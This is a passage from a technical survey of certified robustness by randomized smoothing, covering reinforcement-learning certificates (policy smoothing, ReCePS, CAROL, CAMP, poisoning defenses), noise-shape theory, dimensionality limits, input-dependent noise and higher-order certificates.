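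Sampling error does not explain the difference between policy smoothing and ReCePS either. For ReCePS, Mu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average. For most tasks with many possible scores, policy smoothing can use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of all the threshold probabilities at once. Both inequalities give the same basic margin, about 0.016 for 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence. With this margin, the certificates for the 3-point game are 1.66 for policy smoothing and 1.59 for ReCePS. For Cartpole, Kumar and colleagues estimated each threshold probability separately with the Clopper-Pearson method and obtained slightly better policy smoothing certificates still.

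A more likely explanation involves the lowest possible reward. For a hockey-stick divergence, f* is infinite when its argument exceeds 1, so ν and η are permitted only if η + ε − J/ν is at most 1 for every reward the policy could receive. Hoeffding's inequality also needs the full range of possible values. The published algorithm takes its rewards from sampled episodes, so it can overstate the guarantee if it treats the lowest sampled reward as the lowest possible one.

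Suppose a policy scores 2 points in almost every noisy episode but 0 in one of every 10,000. A sample of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no zeros. If it contains none, the algorithm would guarantee 2 points for any attack budget. But in the worst game with this reward distribution, an attacker with a budget of 4σ can force a 0 in 61% of episodes, which lowers the mean to 0.78. Assuming a minimum reward is unsafe because it does not change the game, unlike CROP's clipping of Q-values, which changes the policy.

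This explanation fits the results. Mu and colleagues found that their advantage grew with the budget, was especially clear in Freeway, and shrank as the noise increased. They suggest that it shrank because noisier rewards make the optimisation less accurate. But more noise also makes bad episodes more common, which brings the lowest reward in the sample closer to the true minimum.

The budgets in Freeway were also very large compared with the noise, reaching 0.4, or 13σ at the lower noise level of 0.03. Even if a policy succeeds in all 10,000 noisy episodes, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that its success rate is at least 99.95%. The guaranteed rate at a budget of 6σ is then below 0.4%, so a curve that stays clearly above zero beyond that budget cannot be a valid certificate based on these data. At smaller budgets, a baseline with too few thresholds could account for some of the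 difference.

### Other norms and attacks on actions

ReCePS also covers ℓ1 budgets by limiting the total variation distance, which is the hockey-stick divergence with t = 1. A separate ℓ1 certificate is unnecessary for Gaussian noise, because an ℓ2 certificate covers every ℓ1 attack with the same numerical budget. In the 3-point game, the total variation limit gives 1.61 and the ℓ2 certificate gives 1.72.

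The method's more distinctive extension covers attacks on actions, which policy smoothing does not. The budget is the number of steps at which the attacker can change the action. The method adds randomness to the policy's actions instead of its observations. The policy sometimes takes an action other than its highest-ranked one, which makes an attacker's change harder to distinguish from ordinary randomness. Mu and colleagues bound the effect of the attack with a Rényi divergence. They tested this in Cartpole, with probabilities of 0.16 and 0.3 of taking such an action and budgets of up to ten changed actions. A higher probability improved robustness, but it also makes the policy take more bad actions when there is no attack.

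### Tracking every state an attack could cause

*Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduced CAROL, which certifies policies without adding noise to the observations. The certificates cover observations that can move only a limited distance in the ℓ∞ norm at each step. CAROL uses abstract interpretation, a program verification technique that calculates with sets of states instead of single states. It can use sets such as intervals, which give a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state.

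Their example is a two-step task that starts in state 1. The policy's action equals the state it observes, and the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The reward at each step is the state plus the action. The next state is the same sum plus random noise with mean zero, and the calculation below leaves that noise out:

1. The policy observes something between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward is between 1.5 and 2.5.
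2. The next state is also between 1.5 and 2.5, and the policy observes something between 1 and 3.
3. The second reward is between 2.5 and 5.5, which puts the total between 4 and 8.

The mean reward is 6 without an attack, and the certificate guarantees at least 4 under attack. The bound is exact in this example because an attacker who lowers both observations by 0.5 reduces the mean to 4.

This calculation requires the rules of the environment, which a reinforcement learning program usually doesn't have, so CAROL learns a model of the environment while it trains the policy. It also includes the gap between the ordinary reward and the guaranteed reward in the training objective, which pushes the policy towards behaviour that CAROL can certify.

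The guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues assume that the error of each prediction stays within a known limit with probability 1 − δ. To bound the true reward, they subtract a constant times 1 − (1 − δ)^T, where T is the number of steps. For δ = 0.001, that factor is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000, so the certificate weakens as episodes get longer. Policy smoothing needs no model, so its bound has no such term.

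Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking and running robots with continuous actions (Hopper, Walker2d, Halfcheetah and Ant). They certified each policy against the model learned with it and against separately learned models, averaging over 20 starting states. The policies performed about as well as those from leading training methods that offer no certificate. These results are not comparable with those for policy smoothing, because the tasks, the norms and the assumptions about the environment all differ. Policy smoothing deals with adversarial perturbations, and only the defender's noise is random, so Yang and colleagues are mistaken when they describe it as dealing with random perturbations.

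### Training policies to earn better certificates

A better policy can have a better certificate under the same formula, as happened with classifiers after 2019. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, apply this idea to policy smoothing. Earlier methods mostly trained smoothed policies on observations with added noise. CAMP adds a training term that encourages a larger certified radius for the action at each step, which improves the certificate for the whole episode. To keep training stable, the policy also learns to imitate a reference policy. Wang and colleagues report up to twice the certified mean reward of earlier training methods.

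Li and colleagues found that training a policy to avoid risk can also help. Their objective is the exponential utility (1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)], with β < 0. For β near zero, this is approximately the mean reward plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variable rewards more heavily. In the 3-point game with β = −0.5, the utility is 1.92 without an attack, and the threshold bounds guarantee 1.40 at B = 0.5σ.

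The experiments used policies trained with different values of β in Cartpole, Lunar Lander, and a machine maintenance problem. Moderately risk-averse policies generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, even when the certificate was for the ordinary mean. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

One possible reason comes from the maintenance problem, where a repair costs 2 while the machine is working and 5 once it has worn out completely. The best policy repairs the machine when its wear passes some threshold, and a risk-averse policy uses a lower threshold. Li and colleagues argue that a small error in the observed wear is then less likely to change the decision. But a threshold that is too low wastes money on early repairs.

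The evidence is weaker at large budgets, where Li and colleagues report the clearest benefit. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and budgets went up to 1, or 20σ. At that budget, the total variation limit is practically 1, which allows any distribution of rewards, so the bound equals the algorithm's minimum possible reward. If this minimum comes from the sample, as it appears to in ReCePS, the comparison shows only which policy's worst sampled episode had the highest reward. Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to improve certificates for policies rather than only calculate them, although CAROL and CAMP came earlier.

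### Attacks on the training data

The methods so far assume that the attacker acts after training. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, and an attacker who can alter some of those records may be able to make the policy learn bad behaviour. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) certifies policies against this threat. The budget is the amount of training data the attacker can change.

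Liu and colleagues train the policy with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of each record. In the simplest form of this guarantee, changing a given number of records can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^β, where β now measures the privacy loss. If rewards are never negative, the expected reward can then fall by at most the same factor, so a β of 0.69 guarantees at least half the original expected reward. They report that performance falls by no more than 50% when an attacker poisons up to 7% of the data, compared with up to 0.008% of the data for an earlier method. The method can also certify individual actions, and it works in random environments and with continuous actions. But the certificate does not cover perturbed observations once the policy is in use.

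### When the certified policy is not the one in use

All the smoothing certificates apply to the policy with noise added, which may perform too poorly to be useful. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies agents that must reach their destinations without colliding while an attacker perturbs what they observe. Smoothing the trained policies with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every training method. The study therefore deploys the policy without smoothing and reports the certificate only as a check that training made the policy less sensitive to small changes.

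The certificate guarantees only that the smoothed policy keeps the same action within the certified radius, so the policy in use might still change its action there.

These certificates also cover the stability of each action, not the success of the whole task. The largest average radius in the study was 0.207, which corresponds to a vote share of about 98% in the two-class formula with σ = 0.10. A policy can therefore choose its actions very consistently under noise and still fail in about a third of its runs. A certificate on the total reward would have reflected those failures.

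## Can a different noise distribution give a better bound?

Policy smoothing and most of the classifier certificates so far use Gaussian noise, and their bounds are tight only for that noise. Another distribution has different likelihood ratios and a different worst-case model, so the same vote share can give a larger or smaller certified radius. The vote shares also change, because some kinds of noise hide an image more than others. A fair comparison therefore keeps the noise strength fixed, usually measured by the standard deviation σ per pixel.

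*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, by Yang, Duan and colleagues, gives a simple formula for the tight radius under ℓ1 budgets. It applies when the noise is independent across pixels and every pixel has the same symmetric, log-concave density (roughly, one peak and tails no heavier than exponential). The tight radius is then the value that the noise in one pixel stays below with probability p. Earlier work had used Laplace noise for ℓ1 budgets, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails. The next table applies the formula with σ = 1.

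| Share of the winner | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 1.70 |

Uniform noise certifies the most when the vote is close, and Laplace noise when it is nearly unanimous.

### Matching the shape of the noise to the attack

When noise is uniform over a region, the worst-case model loses every vote from the part of the region that the attack's shift leaves uncovered, as in the earlier cube example. For a given volume, the best region is therefore the one that loses the least volume under the worst allowed shift.

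For a two-pixel image, a region of area 1 and a small ℓ1 budget r, the worst shift uncovers an area of about r if the region is a square, 1.13r if it is a disc and 1.41r if it is a diamond. The diamond has the same shape as the ℓ1 ball, so matching the region to the shape of the attack is the worst of these three choices.

Yang, Duan and colleagues prove that the best region is a Wulff crystal, a shape from the study of how crystals minimise their surface energy. It is a cube for ℓ1 budgets and a ball for ℓ2. For ℓ∞, it is a diamond when the input has two pixels and a 12-sided solid when it has three. With many pixels, the shape is too complicated to sample from easily, but a sphere is a good substitute.

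For non-uniform noise, the theorem shows that Wulff-shaped surfaces of constant density are best for inputs where the winner has barely more than half the votes. It does not cover larger majorities, so the researchers tested those experimentally.

### Calculating the radius

One way to calculate radii is the level set method, which divides the noise distribution into surfaces of equal density and adds up how much of each surface lies in the worst-case region. Its bound is as tight as the one from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, but it works only for very symmetric noise, such as noise with spherical or cubic surfaces, and it gives a table of radii instead of a formula.

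The differential method extends the slope argument of Salman and colleagues. Let s(u) be the fastest rate at which the winner can lose votes under a tiny attack, for any model, when its share is u. The certified radius is the integral of 1/s(u) from one half to p. For uniform noise between −γ and γ, the rate under an ℓ1 attack is always 1/(2γ), so the radius is again γ(2p − 1). This method covers more distributions, but like other slope arguments, it can be loose for larger attacks.

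One example is noise whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the noise. Its certified ℓ1 radius is 2dλ(p − ½) for d pixel values. This radius grows in proportion to d, but so does the noise, since the average of ‖z‖∞ is dλ. Uniform noise in a cube of half-width dλ gives the same radius. In the experiments, other noise whose surfaces of equal density are cubes matched uniform noise but did not beat it.

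In 2020, uniform noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 1 to 49%, from 40% with Laplace noise. Stability training, which teaches the network to give similar outputs with and without noise, raised it to 55%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 4, the best result in the paper was 33%, with pre-training on extra images. A year later, Levine and Feizi reported substantially larger ℓ1 certificates on both datasets with their splitting noise. For ℓ2 budgets, none of the other spherical distributions did better than Gaussian noise.

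### Converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞

Many attacks in the literature change every pixel slightly, so researchers also want certificates for ℓ∞ and other norms above ℓ2. The ℓq norm is the q-th root of the sum of the absolute changes raised to the power q. (The literature usually writes ℓp, but p is the vote share here.) For q ≥ 2, Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓq radius of

σΦ⁻¹(p) / d^(1/2 − 1/q),

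which is the ℓ2 radius divided by d^(1/2 − 1/q). For ℓ∞, the divisor is √d. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε makes a change of ℓ2 size ε√d, and this corner of the ℓ∞ ball is the point farthest from the original image. The conversion itself loses nothing, because the shifts that the vote share proves safe form exactly an ℓ2 ball, and the corners touch its surface.

A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/388, or about 0.66/255. This is less than one brightness level, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. To cover a change of 8 levels in every pixel, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 12.2. With p = 0.9, that requires σ equal to 9.5 times the full range from black to white.

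### Why other noise cannot do much better

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. They proved that the largest ℓq radius this noise can certify shrinks with the input dimension d at the same rate as for Gaussian noise.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. If an attacker brightens every pixel by ε, the average brightness also rises by ε. The average of the noise has a standard deviation of only σ/√d, because independent errors largely cancel, so a base model that uses only the average can detect a very small attack. Suppose this model outputs B when the average is more than 3σ/√d above its true value, and A otherwise. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality implies that A gets at least 90% of the votes without an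 attack, but that B gets the majority once ε exceeds 4σ/√d. Therefore, no certificate based on p = 0.9 can guarantee more than 4σ/√d, while Gaussian noise guarantees 1.28σ/√d.

Other noise distributions can give much smaller radii than this limit. The ℓ∞ radius for uniform noise, which was 0.000007 in the earlier example, shrinks as 1/d. Gaussian noise with the same σ would certify a radius about 280 times as large.

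The argument relies on independence. If the noise brightened or darkened all pixels together, the average would stay noisy and hide the attack. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop this assumption. They require only that the system adds noise from one fixed distribution, and that the guarantee holds for every base model whenever the winner leads by more than a margin m. For an ℓ∞ radius of ε, their proof has three steps:

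1. No allowed shift may change the probability of any region by more than m, since otherwise some base model would break the guarantee.
2. Along the direction of a shift, no interval as long as the shift can then contain more than m of the probability, which forces the noise to spread out.
3. At least d/2 perpendicular directions lead to shifts of ℓ∞ size ε and ℓ2 size at least ε√(d/2). The noise has to spread out along all of them, and Pythagoras' theorem adds up the variances.

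The average variance per pixel must therefore be at least ε²d(1 − m)/(800m²). For a general ℓq norm, d^(1 − 2/q) replaces d, so the required variance grows with the dimension whenever q > 2. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best way to certify ℓ∞ robustness by smoothing.

That conclusion concerns the growth rate. They did not try to optimise the constant. For 8 brightness levels on a 224 by 224 image with a lead of 0.8, their inequality requires a σ of only 0.24, a noise level many classifiers can handle.

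Combining the two arguments gives a stronger limit, which is in neither paper. Suppose the attacker randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, and the base model averages the noise with matching signs. Over all choices of signs, the mean variance of this average is σ²/d even if the noise is correlated, because the correlations cancel. Some pattern of signs therefore has at most that variance, so the limit of 4σ/√d applies again for that pattern. With p = 0.9, no added noise can certify more than about 3.1 times the Gaussian ℓ∞ radius at the same average variance. Certifying a radius of eight levels would require σ to be at least 3.0.

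The same attack limits the ℓ2 radius to 4σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a similar ℓ2 limit for symmetric noise, which Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues proved in 2021. This limit equals 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a fraction p of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius grows as σ√d, so the limit stays at about 5σ in any high dimension, although the 2024 paper describes it as shrinking with d.

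### A limit for noise that depends on the input

Yang, Duan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the radius that holds even if the noise distribution is different at every input. They assume that in a two-class system, a winner with a vote share of at least ½ + s keeps its majority within a radius ε. They also assume that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base model's vote shares differ noticeably between them. If s is small enough compared with that difference, ε is at most a constant times d^(1/q − 1/2) for ℓq norms with q ≥ 2, and at most a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

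The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input to the distribution of its noisy copies. It measures the distance between two distributions by their total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any region. The assumptions require the map to keep nearby inputs close and distant inputs apart. If d pixels each change by 1, up or down at random, the whole change still has an ℓ∞ size of 1. But d comparable steps in total variation typically add up to at least a constant times √d, so the map must distort distances by a factor that grows as √d. Mathematicians call this difference between the two spaces a difference in cotype.

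The second assumption, which Yang, Duan and colleagues call very mild, is stronger than it sounds for ℓ∞, because two images can be 1 apart when they differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other. A useful image classifier rarely needs to distinguish such images. Noise can hide any single pixel and still leave the picture recognisable, especially when the image has many pixels.

### How far does higher resolution help?

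Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. In their construction, doubling an image's width and height doubles the certified ℓ2 radius, but it also doubles √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The penalty for dimension therefore disappears if the extra pixels only enlarge the same picture, but it returns if the task depends on fine detail, because averaging blocks of pixels destroys that detail.

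Results that Sun and colleagues report for Carlini and colleagues' denoising method suggest that real datasets lie in between. The method certified 38% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and 35% of ImageNet images at 1.5. ImageNet images, at 224 by 224 pixels, are seven times as wide and high as CIFAR-10 images. If resolution alone determined the radius, it would be about seven times as large for ImageNet, but it was only twice as large. In ℓ∞ terms, the radius fell from about 3.5 brightness levels to 1. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

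### Different noise for different pixels

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proposes UCAN, a framework that gives each pixel its own noise level to widen the gap between the vote shares of the top two classes. For Gaussian noise, dividing each pixel's value by its σ reduces the problem to the ordinary one, where every pixel has the same noise level, and the safe region in the original pixel space is an ellipsoid.

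For example, suppose σ is 0.25 for the pixels that matter most and 1 for the rest, and the winner's share is 0.95. The region extends 1.64 along an unimportant pixel but only 0.41 along an important one, so the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is 0.41. Ordinary noise with σ = 0.5 gives the same radius with a share of only 0.79. The ellipsoid contains many more perturbations than the ball of radius 0.41, but an attacker limited in ℓ2 norm can put the whole perturbation on the pixels with the least noise.

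### Choosing the noise level for each input

An image near a decision boundary needs weak noise, while one far from any boundary can benefit from stronger noise. Several groups therefore optimised the noise level σ separately for each test image and applied the usual formula. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) show in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that these certificates are not valid, because the attacked image may get a different σ from the original.

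Even a small difference in σ matters in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, and the ℓ2 length of the noise is almost constant at σ√d. This is about 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and 24.9 for σ = 0.45, and the length varies by only about 0.35. Suppose a base model answers A when the noise is longer than 26.3 and B when it is shorter. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.45 then moves almost every vote from A to B, even if the image barely changes. The worst-case model now answers B inside a ball rather than on one side of a flat boundary.

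Súkeník and colleagues calculate how similar the two noise levels must be. If p = 0.999 and the attacked image has the smaller σ, that σ must be at least 95.3% of the original on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. Below these ratios, robustness can't be certified at any radius. A useful radius requires an even closer match. They also give a valid method in which σ changes by at most 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, this method did better than constant noise at low noise levels but generally worse at higher ones.

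Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and certifying that every attacked image in the certified region gets the same σ as the original, so the ordinary theorem applies. They credit a proof based on slopes for letting them choose σ this way, but the Neyman-Pearson proof works equally well once σ is constant in the region. Earlier valid methods stored a region around each test image and fixed σ within it, which made answers depend on the images that came before.

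The smoothed model that chooses σ uses fixed noise, at least as strong as the strongest option on the list. Each of the two certificates may fail with probability 0.05%, so both hold with probability at least 99.9%. An image near the border between two choices gets a small radius, however decisive its classification is. The ImageNet results, as certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, were:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
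|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image, classifier fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At each radius, one of the fixed noise levels does better than the adaptive system. Its advantage is that it performs fairly well at every radius, though it needs about 60% more computation. The ℓ∞ limit still applies, because each certified region uses ordinary Gaussian noise.

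### Keeping the noise within the range of valid images

Noise can also depend on the input without anyone choosing a σ, for example when a system keeps only the noisy copies whose pixel values all lie between black and white. The distribution of the remaining noise then differs from image to image. An earlier example showed that counting votes only among retained copies can be unsafe. But Khilji and colleagues prove that the Gaussian formula remains valid for those votes if the retained set is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of valid images is a fixed cube, so it meets both conditions.

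The variance of the retained noise helps explain the difference, because it determines how fast the retained distribution changes as the input moves. If the retained set is convex, the variance never exceeds σ² in any direction. In the earlier example, which discarded everything between −1 and 1, the variance is about 2.5σ² when the input is at the centre, so a small move shifts many votes from one side to the other. For non-convex sets, a proven upper bound on the variance still gives a valid radius through Rényi divergence. With one such filter on an image classifier, this method certified more images than counting the discarded copies did.

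## Can a tight bound be beaten by learning more about the model?

Changing the noise produces a different smoothed model, but a researcher can also keep the same smoothed model and learn more about its base model. A new fact can only remove base models from the set that a tight bound has to cover, so it never lowers the bound. It raises the bound if it rules out the worst case, which for Gaussian noise is the half-space model.

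Measuring the vote share at a second noise level can distinguish two models that have the same certified radius. With noise of σ = 1, the band model from the first section and the threshold model both give A 54% of the votes at x = 0, so both get a certified radius of 0.1. At σ = 0.5, more copies land inside the band, so the band model's share for A drops to 22%, while the threshold model's share rises to 58%.

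By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, among all regions that contain 46% of the copies at σ = 1, the band contains the most at σ = 0.5 (78%). Only the band model therefore gives B both of these shares, so knowing them raises its certified radius from 0.1 to its true value, infinity.

This works only if the shares are exact. If sampling leaves a margin of 0.6 percentage points on the second share, a model could stop answering B for 0.5% of the σ = 1 copies, at the edges of the band, and answer B beyond 2.58 instead. That model changes its answer when the input moves by 2.5, so no certificate from these data can exceed 2.5.

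### Perfect and noise-based certificates

Ettedgui and colleagues call a certificate of this kind noise-based. Let q₀ be the smoothed model's noise and Q a list of noises that includes q₀. The noise-based certificate is the tight bound given only the base model's vote shares under every noise in Q. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues is the case where Q contains only q₀. The perfect certificate is the exact bound for the actual base model. The extra noises are used only to gather information, so they do not affect the smoothed model's accuracy.

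A generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Chernoff and Scheffé published in 1952, gives the worst-case model for several facts. With the input at the origin, the model answers A wherever

q₀(z − δ) ≤ k₁q₁(z) + … + kₙqₙ(z),

where q₁ to qₙ are the densities of the noises in Q and the weights k make the vote shares match. With one noise, this is the familiar threshold on the likelihood ratio.

Ettedgui and colleagues study the gap between the two certificates for uniform noise inside a ball, using models whose decision boundary is a cone with its tip at the input. The gap is largest when the cone is so narrow that the model practically always answers A. If a CIFAR-10 image is shifted by a tenth of the ball's radius, the old and new balls share only 0.6% of their volume, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. The single-noise certificate therefore guarantees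 A only 0.6% of the vote, even though the model practically always answers A.

They also looked for evidence of a gap in trained networks. With uniform noise, the single-noise certificate can be exact only if the vote share falls as the ball grows. When they enlarged the radius by 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This suggests that the certificate often understates robustness, but doesn't show by how much. The count includes tiny increases, so sampling error could account for some of them.

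Their main theorem is that a finite list of noises can bring the noise-based certificate as close to the perfect one as desired. The proof divides the space around the input into small cubes and uses uniform noise on each. If the model answers A for every noisy copy in a cube, the worst-case model must also answer A throughout that cube. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension, so a CIFAR-10 image would need 10³⁰⁷² cubes with ten along each axis.

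Knowing something about the boundary's shape can reduce the number of noises needed. If the boundary is a cone with its tip at a known point, two uniform noises are enough to find its angle. However, nobody knows the shape of a large network's boundary in advance, and Ettedgui and colleagues did not build a working certificate. Fitting the weights k is also a hard optimisation problem, although with n uniform noises there are at most 2ⁿ candidate regions.

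Useful information about the model can also be impractical to obtain by sampling. For the model that always answers A, a unanimous vote in a ball with a 10% larger radius would raise the guarantee from 0.6% to 100%, because the larger ball contains the shifted one. But for a CIFAR-10 image, the shifted ball occupies only about one part in 10¹²⁷ of the larger ball, so no realistic number of unanimous samples can rule out a model that answers B in nearly all of the shifted ball.

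### A second vote under different noise

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turn the idea into a working method that uses two vote shares. They prove that one additional noise distribution can be enough for an exact certificate, but it must cover exactly the region where the base model gives one particular answer, so that the second vote is unanimous. Choosing such a distribution requires knowing that region, which the researcher does not know.

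A practical choice is the smoothing noise restricted to a ball around the input. Suppose A gets 90% of the ordinary votes but all the votes inside a ball that contains half the noise. A half-space model cannot match this. Its boundary passes 1.28σ from the input, while the ball's radius is about σ√d for d pixel values, so the boundary cuts through the ball, and about 10% of the votes inside would go to B.

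For their high-dimensional result, Li and colleagues smooth with a generalised Gaussian distribution, whose density also includes a negative power of the noise's length. Ordinary Gaussian noise has almost the same length in every copy, so a shift much smaller than the ball's radius can push most copies out of the ball. The generalised noise varies widely in length, so only a shift comparable to the radius has the same effect.

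They assume that the base model answers correctly on practically every copy inside a ball that contains a fixed fraction of ordinary Gaussian noise. For large enough d, the certified ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ at any resolution. The limits in the previous section still hold, because they apply to certificates based on the vote share alone. The worst-case models behind those limits give wrong answers inside the ball, so the new assumption excludes them.

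Li and colleagues report that a well-trained ImageNet model may satisfy the assumption for a significant portion of images, but sampling cannot confirm it. Even 50,000 unanimous votes show only that the true vote share is at least 99.985%, with 99.95% confidence. In the worst case, the remaining 0.015% lies where it does the most damage. In their simulations, this error quickly suppressed the growth with √d.

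The measured gains are smaller but consistent. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10, in both cases for networks trained on noisy images. Each image took 100,000 runs of the model, split between the two noises, so verifying the second fact takes about as little computation as verifying the first. Li and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight for the two vote shares together, by showing that the minimisation over models has the same value as a simpler problem with two unknown weights.

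In 2022, ordinary Gaussian smoothing with stronger training and the usual formula gave certified accuracy similar to or slightly higher than these results. Double sampling roughly doubled the radius for a network trained on ordinary Gaussian noise, but the gain was smaller for networks trained on the generalised noise. Li and colleagues suggest designing training methods for the new certificate.

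### The slope of the vote share

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) independently studied whether measuring how fast the vote share changes at the input can improve the bound. A half-space has the steepest slope possible for its vote share, so a lower measured slope rules out a half-space.

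The new worst-case model answers A in a slab between two parallel boundaries and B on both sides. Let the boundaries lie at uσ and vσ along the direction of the attack, and let g be the slope. They satisfy

Φ(v) − Φ(u) = p and φ(v) − φ(u) = σg.

After a shift of length r, the guaranteed share is Φ(v − r/σ) − Φ(u − r/σ). At the maximum slope, u moves to minus infinity and the slab becomes a half-space. At zero slope, the input lies exactly in the middle of the slab, which gives the largest radius. The possible gains for σ = 1 are:

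| Vote share | Radius from the vote share alone | Radius if the slope is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The first row applies to the band model, whose slope at x = 0 is zero by symmetry. Its certified radius quadruples but is still finite, because two B regions on opposite sides of the input, each with half of the B votes, are enough to give zero slope. The B region does not have to surround the input evenly.

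Levine and colleagues prove that this bound is tight for the vote share and slope, so they call the small gain "a fundamental negative result".

The slope is also much harder to measure than the vote share. Setting each noise vector to zero unless its copy gets the answer A, then averaging all the vectors and dividing by σ², gives the gradient, whose length is the slope. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that the full gradient takes about 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. Estimating only the length takes fewer, and both groups designed estimators for it. But on handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gains below 10 million samples per image.

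They therefore propose dipole smoothing, a measurement that takes less computation. It runs the base model on pairs of copies with opposite noise, x + ε and x − ε, and records how often both copies get the answer A and how often only the first does. If the copies that get the answer B often come in opposite pairs, a shift towards one moves the input away from the other. For the band model, opposite copies always get the same answer, and the dipole certificate also gives 0.43. The certificate is tight for the two measured probabilities, and the number of samples it needs does not grow with the dimension. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the improvements were modest, and some large radii shrank slightly because the pairs provide fewer independent samples.

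Knowing the gradient's direction can improve a certificate more when the attacker cannot follow that direction. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can always push against the gradient, so only its length matters. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing one pixel, which usually moves the input in a very different direction from the gradient. Mohapatra and colleagues obtained significantly larger ℓ1 radii on CIFAR-10, and significantly larger ℓ2 radii for an attacker who can change only the red channel. The ℓ1 results were still below those for uniform noise, but the same Gaussian-smoothed model also kept its strong ℓ2 certificates.

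They also prove that the value and all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed score at one point determine the score everywhere. Measuring every derivative would therefore give an exact certificate for inputs where the winner has a majority. Like the grid of cubes, this shows that smoothing can certify more than the vote share alone allows, but taking all the measurements is impractical.

### Symmetries built into the model

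Some facts about a model follow from its design and can be known without sampling. For example, a classifier for point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface, may give the same answer when the whole object is moved or rotated. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) prove that Gaussian smoothing preserves these symmetries and derive two kinds of certificates that use them.

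The simpler one starts with the ordinary certified ball. If moving or rotating an attacked cloud can bring it back into this ball, the model's answer cannot have changed. For example, if an attacker moves 50 of a cloud's 100 points by 0.1 in the same direction, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.71. Moving the whole cloud back by 0.05 reduces this to 0.5, which is the size the certificate has to cover.

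The other certificate finds the worst model among those with the symmetry. It gives the same guarantees as the simple certificate for translations, so the simple certificate is already tight there, but it is strictly stronger for rotations. A half-space model generally lacks rotational symmetry because a rotation can move an input across its boundary. The worst model with that symmetry instead compares likelihoods averaged over all rotations.

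The difference is large when the cloud is tiny compared with the noise. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.8 and a cloud of ℓ2 size 0.01, the certified radius against an attack that enlarges the cloud rises from about 0.4 to 0.73. The noise hides the cloud's orientation, so if rotations don't change a model's output, its vote share cannot fall as fast as that of a half-space classifier.

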